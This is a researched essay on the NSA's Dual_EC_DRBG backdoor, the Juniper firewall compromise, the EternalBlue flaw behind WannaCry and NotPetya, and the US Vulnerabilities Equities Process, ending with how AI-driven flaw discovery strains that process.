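When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers use random numbers to agree on a new secret key. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can calculate the key instead of searching for it, no matter how strong the cipher is.

A computer can gather true randomness from unpredictable physical events inside the machine, but too slowly to supply every key. Software therefore uses a pseudorandom number generator to stretch a small random starting value into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each step, it calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. It adds no new randomness, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

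Some of a random number generator's outputs are public. A web server opens a connection by sending a random number unencrypted, so that no two connections look the same, and may use the generator's next output to make a secret key. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015), a sound generator must therefore make it impossible to work back from an output to its internal state.

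### How the backdoor works

Dual_EC_DRBG works with points on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding two points on such a curve to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point Q gives a point called sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even if s is enormous, but there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to find s from Q and sQ in a reasonable time.

The standard supplies two points, P and Q. From state s, the generator calculates sQ and takes its x-coordinate, a 256-bit number. It drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240. It then calculates sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the new state.

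The danger is that P and Q may be related. Suppose whoever chose them made P equal to dQ, where d is a secret number. Multiplying sQ by d then gives sP, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. Someone who knows d and can recover sQ from an output can therefore compute the generator's next state with a single multiplication.

The 16 missing bits offer little protection because they have only 65,536 possible values. Only about half of those values correspond to a point on the curve, according to *The basic back door*, a page on Bernstein and colleagues' Project Bullrun website. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by d, treats the result as the state and checks whether it predicts the next output.

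A toy version shows the trick with small numbers. It uses powers instead of multiples of points, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Q is 5 and the secret number d is 3, so P is 10, the remainder when 5³, or 125, is divided by 23. The generator starts in state 4.

| | User's computer | Eavesdropper who knows d |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 5⁴ = 625, remainder 4 | Sees 4 |
| Next state | 10⁴ = 10,000, remainder 18 | 4³ = 64, remainder 18 |
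| Next output | 5¹⁸, remainder 6 | 5¹⁸, remainder 6 |

The eavesdropper never learns that the first state was 4, but can predict every number after the first. Other people see only the 5, the 10 and the outputs. To make the same predictions, they would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10, which is easy with numbers this small but hard with points on the real curve.

A designer can prove that there is no such secret, usually by scrambling a published string of text or digits with a standard function and using the result to set Q. Others can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns how Q relates to P. The way the designer chose P and Q therefore matters more than anything else about the algorithm.

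### Minding the Ps and Qs

Work on a standard for generating random numbers began around 1998 in a banking committee under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, wrote in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that it became mainly a NIST and NSA project. Kostyuk and Landau think starting at ANSI suited the NSA, because few universities paid for its expensive membership. Academic cryptographers, who normally examine NIST's proposals closely, had little chance to see this one early.

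The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had its own draft, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The American delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the algorithm, with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO adopted a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005.

NIST held a public workshop on random numbers in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the software company Entrust presented Dual_EC_DRBG. The algorithm was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, which Johnson justified by saying it offered "increased assurance". Bernstein and colleagues found no public document from the time naming the NSA as its designer.

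NIST's own staff lacked the expertise to evaluate the algorithm. In an internal draft, Kelsey praised it as a choice for very conservative designers, then told his colleagues in a note, "I'm really blowing smoke here." He asked for help from someone who understood the mathematics and suggested "one of the NSA guys".

On 27 October 2004, in an email headed "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Somebody had picked a secret number and calculated Q from it, and anyone who kept that number could work out d. Johnson added that Q could have come from a safer method, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

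Others on the committee noticed the backdoor. In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described it and ways to use or avoid it. They suggested that the secret number could serve as an escrow key for law enforcement, much as Clipper's unit keys did. Brown later said he had wanted to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", and had expected the committee to drop the default points once people heard about it.

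The American patent office sends applications that might affect national security to the defence agencies, which can ask it to keep them secret. According to Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*, an NSA reviewer recommended on 2 February 2006 that Certicom's application stay public. So the agency had a written description of the backdoor four months before NIST published the standard. It is unclear why the reviewer didn't recommend secrecy. The reviewer may not have known who designed the algorithm, or may have thought that a secrecy order would attract attention.

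Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, also raised the problem with the ANSI committee in 2005. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. It did not object to other users choosing their own points. Kelsey recalled that the threat did not seem real to the committee. Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but did not ask whether someone could have corrupted it.

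NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how to generate other points. But the standard advised against generating them, and products that used them could not be certified. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to the government therefore had a strong reason to keep the NSA's points.

In the spring of 2006, two papers by outside researchers reported another defect. The generator's outputs were slightly biased, so some patterns of bits came up more often than they should. The obvious repair, outputting far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had to guess too many missing bits. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in the standard, so users could choose another.

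### The warning of 2007

NIST's March 2007 revision of the standard made the backdoor more useful. The standard lets a program mix fresh data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version this could defeat the attack. The generator mixed the new data into s before multiplying it by P, so the sP that the attacker calculated was not the next state. The 2007 version calculated sP at the end of each request and mixed in the new data afterwards, so an attacker could again find the state and then had only to guess the added data.

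The official purpose of the change was to protect numbers the generator had already produced if someone later stole its state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler repair that would have done this without restoring the backdoor. NIST's choice is what one would expect from somebody protecting the backdoor, but an honest committee might also have missed the better repair.

That August, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the possible backdoor in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They said that whoever chose P and Q could have kept the secret number, and that users had no way to find out. They did not accuse the NSA of planting the backdoor.

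In November the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of Wired not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that, because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, it would not withdraw the algorithm. This wrongly put the burden of proof on outsiders, who could not produce such evidence unless somebody leaked it. The designers could have quickly removed the doubt by choosing a new Q openly.

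Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG, and one of the best known used it by default. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use such a slow and suspect algorithm.

### The Snowden documents and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents described the SIGINT Enabling Project, which worked with technology companies, sometimes covertly, to influence the design of their products. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technology.

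The Times described a 2006 standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. It did not name the standard, but it was almost certainly referring to Dual_EC_DRBG. The newspaper reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse".

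NIST reopened the standard for public comment five days later and soon advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. It removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations in April 2014. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) acknowledged that people had pointed out both the bias and the possible backdoor while NIST was still writing the standard. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and the standard's editors had ignored or played down outside criticism. NIST later changed its procedures and its dealings with the NSA.

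Dual_EC_DRBG spread through BSafe, a toolkit made by the company RSA that other companies used to add encryption to their products. Two people familiar with the contract told the Reuters journalist Joseph Menn (*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, December 2013) that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the algorithm BSafe's default generator. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. RSA had been a leading opponent of the Clipper chip in the 1990s, so customers had some reason to think it would resist such a request.

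A longer version of the story, iTnews' *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, adds that RSA adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it. An official familiar with the process said the NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government as a reason for NIST to approve it. Former employees said the deal raised no alarm at RSA because business managers handled it instead of technical staff.

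RSA said it always acted in its customers' interest and under no circumstances designed or enabled backdoors in its products. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, called this statement an "artfully worded quasi-denial". RSA may have taken the money without knowing about the backdoor, and several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security. But ignorance became a much weaker excuse after August 2007, and RSA did not tell customers to stop using the algorithm until after the Snowden reports. The NSA declined to comment.

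### What an attack would cost

A backdoor that works mathematically may fail in real software if the software reveals too little of the generator's output. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) tested the Dual EC backdoor on TLS, the system that protects web connections. The researchers did not know the NSA's secret number, d, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with points whose secret number they knew. They then tried to decrypt connections using a cluster of 16 processors.

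| Software | Conditions of the attack | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSafe for C | One connection | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSafe for Java | One connection | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | Attacker also has an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | One connection | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, after repair | Attacker knows all the added data | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL, after repair | Attacker must guess the time to the microsecond | 83 minutes |

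The times vary mostly because the programs reveal different amounts of output. The attack works best with 30 consecutive bytes. RSA's C version sends two consecutive random values that together contain the full 30 bytes. The Java version reveals only 28, so the attacker must guess another 16 bits, which multiplies the work by 65,536. An intelligence agency could still carry out the attack. Bernstein and colleagues, who helped with the study, estimated that 1,000 processors could finish most of the attacks within a minute. An agency could also record connections and decrypt them years later.

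OpenSSL, which many websites use, had a bug that made its version of Dual_EC_DRBG fail whenever someone switched it on. Nobody can have used the algorithm in OpenSSL without fixing the bug, and the researchers had to fix it before they could attack the program. That version had still passed government certification, and a process that missed this bug was unlikely to find a hidden relationship between two points.

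The researchers also found code in RSA's toolkit for a feature called Extended Random, which makes a computer reveal more random data at the start of a connection. Margaret Salter, an NSA employee, had co-written the 2008 proposal for the feature, which the Defense Department had requested. The proposal said the extra data was necessary for "cryptographic parity", a phrase it did not define. Checkoway and colleagues calculated that the feature could make the attack up to 65,000 times faster. It had no other clear purpose, but RSA had left it switched off in the version they tested, so its practical effect was probably small.

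### Was it deliberate?

Nobody has published the NSA's d, an admission that the agency kept it, or a message the agency decrypted with it. The documents establish that the NSA designed the algorithm and generated the points in secret. Johnson's email is good evidence that the agency also blocked a safer method. The Snowden documents show that it was trying to weaken commercial encryption in general. The evidence for the payment to RSA comes from Menn's two sources, although RSA did not clearly deny it. The conclusion that the agency kept d and meant to use it is an inference from all of this.

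Richard George, technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate from 2003 to 2011, gave a more innocent explanation at a conference in May 2014. He said the NSA itself wanted to use the algorithm and needed it in the standard to do so. He said he had told NIST that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow, and that other users could have whatever points they liked.

George's account may be true, but it does not rule out a backdoor, because an agency that held d could safely use the algorithm in its own equipment. It also does not explain why the NSA would stop Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or pay RSA to make the algorithm the default for everyone else. George worked on the defensive side of the agency, so if he did make the request, outsiders who trusted the defensive directorate more than the codebreakers would have been no better protected.

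George added that he had challenged critics to choose their own points and recover the generator's state in practice, and that nobody had done so. Checkoway and colleagues had posted a demonstration of this attack the month before.

Michael Wertheimer, who had recently retired from the NSA, defended its work on standards in a mathematical journal in February 2015. A large group of cryptographers replied in Notices of the AMS (2015), complaining that he had tried to imply there was no backdoor without directly denying that one existed. The French newspaper Le Monde took Wertheimer's article as an admission, according to the blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*.

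If the NSA had been innocent, it could have ended the argument at almost any time by showing how it had generated Q or by supporting a replacement. It did neither in the nearly nine years between Kelsey's first question about Q and the Snowden reports. Most likely, the agency put its offensive mission ahead of its defensive one and used its role as NIST's adviser to serve it.

### Juniper's firewalls

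On the NOBUS view, even a deliberate backdoor like Dual_EC_DRBG was a responsible way to spy, because only someone who knew d could exploit it and foreign services could not calculate d. The Juniper Networks case tested that idea.

In 2008, Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the software of its NetScreen devices, which guard the edge of a company's network and encrypt traffic between its offices. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that Juniper did so because the Defense Department, a major customer, tied some future contracts to the algorithm. Bloomberg's sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who said that the company's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. The department would not discuss the matter.

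Juniper replaced the NSA's point Q with one of its own and never explained where the new point came from. If Juniper chose it honestly, nobody had the secret number, so the NSA could not have used this backdoor. If someone in the government supplied it, the agency might have been able to read the traffic of Juniper's customers.

The company later said it had a second safeguard. The devices were supposed to pass the algorithm's output through another generator before using it, which would have hidden the raw numbers an attacker needs. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study by outside researchers who reverse-engineered the software, found that the second generator never ran. The program was meant to repeat a step until a counter reached 32, but an earlier part had already set that counter to 32.

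The 2008 release also lengthened the random numbers that the devices sent in public, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the change allowed an easy attack that the old length would have blocked. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* identifies no security benefit from the change. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, but the software alone did not show whether they were mistakes.

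In 2012 intruders got into the system where Juniper prepared its software and replaced Q with their own point. They also changed the expected answer in a self-test so the device would not report an error. Customers then installed the altered software as an official update. Anyone who had known the secret number for Juniper's original Q lost access, and the intruders presumably gained it. The researchers confirmed that the attack would work by putting their own Q into a NetScreen device and decrypting its recorded connections.

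In December 2015, more than three years after the change, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. Customers could not have discovered it by testing their devices, because the output looked as random with the new Q as with the old one. A laboratory had certified the software for government use without noticing that the second generator never ran. Juniper first restored its old Q, and removed the algorithm only after the researchers had publicised their findings.

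Bloomberg, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation, reported that investigators had blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence, and Juniper's lawyer told Congress only that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible, as CyberScoop reported. No victims other than Juniper had come forward by 2021, but customers had no reliable way to tell whether anyone had read their traffic.

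The intruders only had to replace one number with another that looked equally random, whereas building a new backdoor usually takes extensive changes that a reviewer might notice. A defender of NOBUS could point out that nobody is known to have discovered the NSA's secret key, d, and that intruders who can rewrite a company's software can do almost anything to it. But NOBUS depended on more than keeping d secret. It also required preventing anyone from replacing that number in any product that used the design.

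In 2018, the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the case. It later said it could not find the report. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the agency concluded that its own algorithm had put American networks at risk.

### The Review Group's finding

President Obama's Review Group (Clarke and colleagues) completed its report in December 2013, after the Snowden reports but two years before Juniper's announcement. In Recommendation 29, the group urged the government to support the creation of encryption standards and not undermine it, not to try to weaken commercial software, and to encourage companies to encrypt more of their data.

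The group reported that the NSA had "made clear" that it did not engineer vulnerabilities into the encryption algorithms that protect global commerce, and had not done so in the past. The agency had also denied demanding changes to products to make spying easier. These statements are hard to reconcile with the evidence about Dual_EC_DRBG, unless the agency thought the algorithm was too obscure to count as protecting global commerce.

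Clarke and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no vulnerability "created by the US Government in generally available commercial software" that let criminals or foreign governments decrypt users' data. They added that the "vast majority" of commercial encryption software appeared to have no backdoor for anyone. The first statement does not rule out a backdoor that only the NSA could open, and the second allows for exceptions.

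When the group wrote this, Juniper had been distributing the intruders' Q for more than a year. The group's members could hardly have known, since Juniper did not know either. But even with access to secret material and the NSA's cooperation, they could not tell the public that an algorithm the agency had designed was exposing American networks to the intruders.

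## EternalBlue and the decision to disclose or keep software flaws

The NSA almost certainly built the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, but most of the flaws its operators exploit are other people's programming mistakes. For those, the agency only has to decide whether to tell the manufacturer. For more than five years it did not tell Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows, which it exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. Somebody stole the tool, and in 2017 attackers used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The government has a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but publishes very little about the results.

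### A mistake in file sharing

EternalBlue attacked Server Message Block, the system Windows computers use to share files and printers. According to the Wikipedia article on EternalBlue, its oldest version mishandled specially crafted messages, which let a remote attacker run programs on the computer that received them.

The mistake was in how Windows recorded the length of a list of file attributes. When another computer sent such a list, Windows set aside enough memory for the valid part. It then tried to correct the recorded length, but changed only the lower 16 bits of a 32-bit number. If an attacker declared a list of 65,536 bytes and only 65,373 were valid, Windows recorded a length of 130,909. It then copied more data than the memory could hold, and the surplus overwrote adjacent memory. An attacker who chose the surplus carefully could take over the machine. Nobody had to open a file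 or click on a link, so a malicious program could spread from computer to computer by itself.

One former NSA employee told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the intelligence from EternalBlue was "unreal", and another said that using the tool was "like fishing with dynamite", as quoted in emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DoD with Dynamite”* (2017). Some staff thought the flaw so dangerous that they wanted to tell Microsoft, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. The American armed forces also used Windows, and emptywheel points out that they were exposed to the same attack when the NSA began using it. The agency was therefore accepting a risk to the public and to systems it had a formal duty to protect.

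### The theft and the attacks

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA, starting with some that attacked firewalls. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, argued in eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* that the leak changed the balance between the agency's wish to exploit flaws and its duty to protect American systems. Once someone has stolen a tool, the NSA can no longer argue that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can exploit the flaw it uses.

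The NSA eventually learned that the thieves might have EternalBlue and warned Microsoft. The date of the warning is not public. Microsoft postponed its February security release and issued a patch in March without crediting anyone for the discovery. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* reports that the company would neither confirm nor deny that the NSA was its source.

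| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American government blamed North Korea for the attack.

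NotPetya looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. It started in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's armed forces. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones, so it would have done some of this damage without EternalBlue.

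Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, defended the NSA, saying that it had identified a risk and told Microsoft, which then issued a patch. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* quotes him but adds that the NSA never made clear to the public how dangerous the flaw was. The patch came out almost two months before WannaCry, and more computer owners might have installed it promptly if they had known that it closed one of the NSA's best ways into Windows.

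A patch in 2012 would have protected far more people, because by 2017 most users would have installed it or replaced their computers. The NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, which may have been very valuable, though outsiders can't judge its value. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the agency acted only when it could no longer keep the flaw from becoming public. By then disclosure did very little harm to the offensive mission, so the timing shows that this mission prevailed over the defensive one.

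### From a secret policy to a public one

The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept it secret. The process covers zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It barely functioned for its first three years. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the security newsletter Zero Day, cites Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that the NSA was reviewing its own discoveries internally and that the cases were not reaching the National Security Council. The agency was already using EternalBlue by then, so it probably made its first decisions about the flaw alone.

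In Recommendation 30 of their December 2013 report, Clarke and colleagues asked the council's staff to take charge of the review process. They wrote that the US government should generally have zero-days patched quickly. It should use one only in rare instances, briefly, for high-priority intelligence, and only after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the case.

Four months later, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read fragments of a web server's memory. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this, revealed that a formal process existed and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". No evidence has since emerged that the NSA knew.

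Daniel followed with a White House statement on 28 April 2014. He wrote that a huge stockpile of secret flaws would not serve national security if it left the internet vulnerable. But disclosure could make the government miss a chance to learn about a terrorist plot or the theft of American secrets, so he ruled out a complete ban on keeping flaws. He listed questions he would want an agency to answer, such as how widely people use the product and whether someone else is likely to find the flaw. He set no time limit, although the Review Group had wanted any use to be brief, and the NSA kept EternalBlue for almost three more years.

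### What the 2017 charter requires

Six months after WannaCry, the Trump administration published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hoarded flaws and stolen hacking tools. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued that the government needed to keep some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

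A case moves through the process as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the manufacturer and the public describes it to the executive secretariat, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies and asks whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to accept the recommendation or object. An objector then has seven business days to reach agreement with the agency that found the flaw.
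4. If they cannot agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it has to.
5. An agency that disputes the decision has five business days to appeal, which takes the case to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at the case again every year, or sooner if it learns that somebody else is exploiting the flaw.

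Everyone on the board comes from one of ten government departments and offices: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA, and the Justice Department's includes the FBI.

The charter gives the board four sets of questions. The defensive ones cover how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The operational ones cover what intelligence or evidence the flaw could yield and whether other methods would work as well. The other two sets cover the government's relations with companies and with other countries. The board is supposed to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using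 it, but the charter doesn't say how much weight to give each consideration. Katie Moussouris, who once helped run security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to measure such risks because it cannot trace every medical device or bank machine that contains its code.

The NSA provides the executive secretariat, so it receives the submissions, notifies the other agencies and keeps the records. The role carries no extra vote, but it puts the board's paperwork in the hands of an agency that is a party to many of the disputes and probably finds more of the flaws than any other member. The 2010 charter assigned the job to the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, while the 2017 version assigns it to the agency as a whole.

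Under the 2017 charter, an agency that finds a flaw in government-built equipment certified by the NSA, or in any cryptography the NSA has certified or approved, must report it to the NSA, which is then responsible for submitting it. This is practical because the NSA knows those products best. But it also means that the NSA is the first to be told when one of its certificates was wrong, and that it writes the recommendation on whether to tell anyone else.

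Some flaws never go through the process, for example because an agency bought them from a dealer under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government that attached conditions. Zero Day explains that dealers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. In those cases the government knows that others may have the flaw, which ought to strengthen the argument for disclosure. The process is also a policy, not a law, so a president can rewrite it, although the administration must notify the congressional intelligence committees.

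### What the numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Manufacturers had fixed some of the others before the agency told them, and it had kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

The percentage gives a trivial bug the same weight as a flaw like EternalBlue, and it doesn't reflect how long the NSA waited before disclosing each one. Menn of Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws for its own attacks before disclosing them. EternalBlue could therefore count as a disclosure, since the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it.

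The only official count so far is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to manufacturers or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The office could not tell Congress how many of the 39 had since been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

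The page omits the number of flaws that the government kept, so the disclosure rate cannot be calculated from it. If the board disclosed 91 percent of the new cases, 29 disclosures would imply that it kept about three. At that rate, the ten older flaws released that year would be more than the board keeps in three years. This could happen if the board was releasing flaws it had accumulated over many years, but also if the true disclosure rate was lower than 91 percent. Congress required public figures going back to 2018, but no count for any other year appears to have come out. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public cannot see how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

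The stockpile may still be fairly small, although even a few dozen flaws can do enormous harm if one of them is EternalBlue. In 2016 the Columbia University researcher Jason Healey asked an audience of hackers whether the NSA held thousands, hundreds or dozens of flaws. Most raised their hands for hundreds and nobody for dozens, but Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that Healey called the popular view a misconception and put the number in the dozens.

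### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 measured how often a second party finds the same flaw, and their answers differed roughly threefold.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 working exploits that a private group built between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before someone publicly disclosed the underlying flaw or new software removed it. In any one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws.

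*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. It estimated that 15 to 20 percent of such flaws are discovered independently by at least two people within a year.

| Annual rate of rediscovery | Chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years | Number found each year in a stockpile of 50 |
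|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent (RAND) | 25 percent | 3 |
| 15 percent (Herr and colleagues, low) | 56 percent | 7 or 8 |
| 20 percent (Herr and colleagues, high) | 67 percent | 10 |

The five-year figures assume that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful, since people probably find the easier flaws first.

Much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. RAND studied exploits written by specialists who had chosen flaws they could use for years, while Herr and his colleagues looked at popular programs whose makers often pay for bug reports, so many people search the same code with similar tools. RAND's sample is closer to what the NSA would want to keep. But RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. A Chinese or Russian agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not appear in the data, so 5.7 percent is probably too low. Herr's estimate is biased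 upward because it leaves out flaws that nobody ever reported.

The chance that others will rediscover a flaw is only part of the risk of keeping it. Neither study measured theft, which is how EternalBlue became public. A target can also capture a tool when someone uses it against them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others had linked to China, was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the originals. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after observing an attack that used them.

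### A flaw that the NSA disclosed

On 14 January 2020 the NSA announced that it had found a serious flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw, CVE-2020-0601, affected the way Windows checked digital certificates, the files used to verify the identity of a website or a software maker.

Some authorities that issue these certificates sign them using elliptic curves. An authority starts from a standard point G, picks a secret number d and publishes the point dG as its public key. Only someone who knows d can sign as the authority. Windows checked that the public key on a certificate matched one it trusted, but it let the sender specify the starting point. An attacker could therefore use the public key itself as the starting point, which made the secret number 1, because multiplying a point by 1 leaves it unchanged. The attacker could then sign a malicious program or a fake website,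 and Windows would accept it as genuine.

Microsoft credited the NSA by name for the first time and said it had seen no attacks that used the flaw. The agency published its own advice urging everyone to install the patch. This addressed the main complaint about its conduct in 2017, when it left the public to guess how serious the danger was. The warning was timely because outside researchers had working demonstrations within about two days.

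The NSA's disclosure of the certificate flaw is good evidence that its defensive side can win, but the decision was easier than the one about EternalBlue. To exploit the certificate flaw, an attacker usually had to intercept a connection or persuade somebody to run a program, so the NSA was giving up a less powerful tool. The Defense Department had also moved most of its computers to Windows 10, which had the flaw. The agency did not say when it found the flaw, so outsiders cannot tell how long it took to decide to disclose it.

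### Flaws that AI finds

The equities process was built for a few dozen cases a year. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. By 13 November, the number of flaws disclosed worldwide that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

Both estimates of rediscovery predate such models and are probably too low now. If several governments and thousands of companies run similar models over the same code, they will often find the same mistakes. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how this could reduce intelligence agencies' stock of secret flaws. A flaw that would once have stayed secret for seven years may now do so for only months, which would make it less valuable to keep and more dangerous to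 leave open. But an agency could instead respond by hurrying to use each flaw before it is fixed.

Under the charter's timetable, a case can take 13 business days to reach the manufacturer even without an objection, while attackers with AI can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit within minutes. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government has to change how it decides which flaws to keep. Morgan Adamski, a former senior NSA official, told Defense One (2026) to expect "a real equity conversation" about the flaws that AI finds.

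President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA's director and other officials. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, find and confirm some itself, and help decide which patches come first. Companies take part voluntarily. Most of the order's other provisions concern AI models and the defence of government computers.

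The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Reports arrive through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software and analysts sort them and pass them to manufacturers. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

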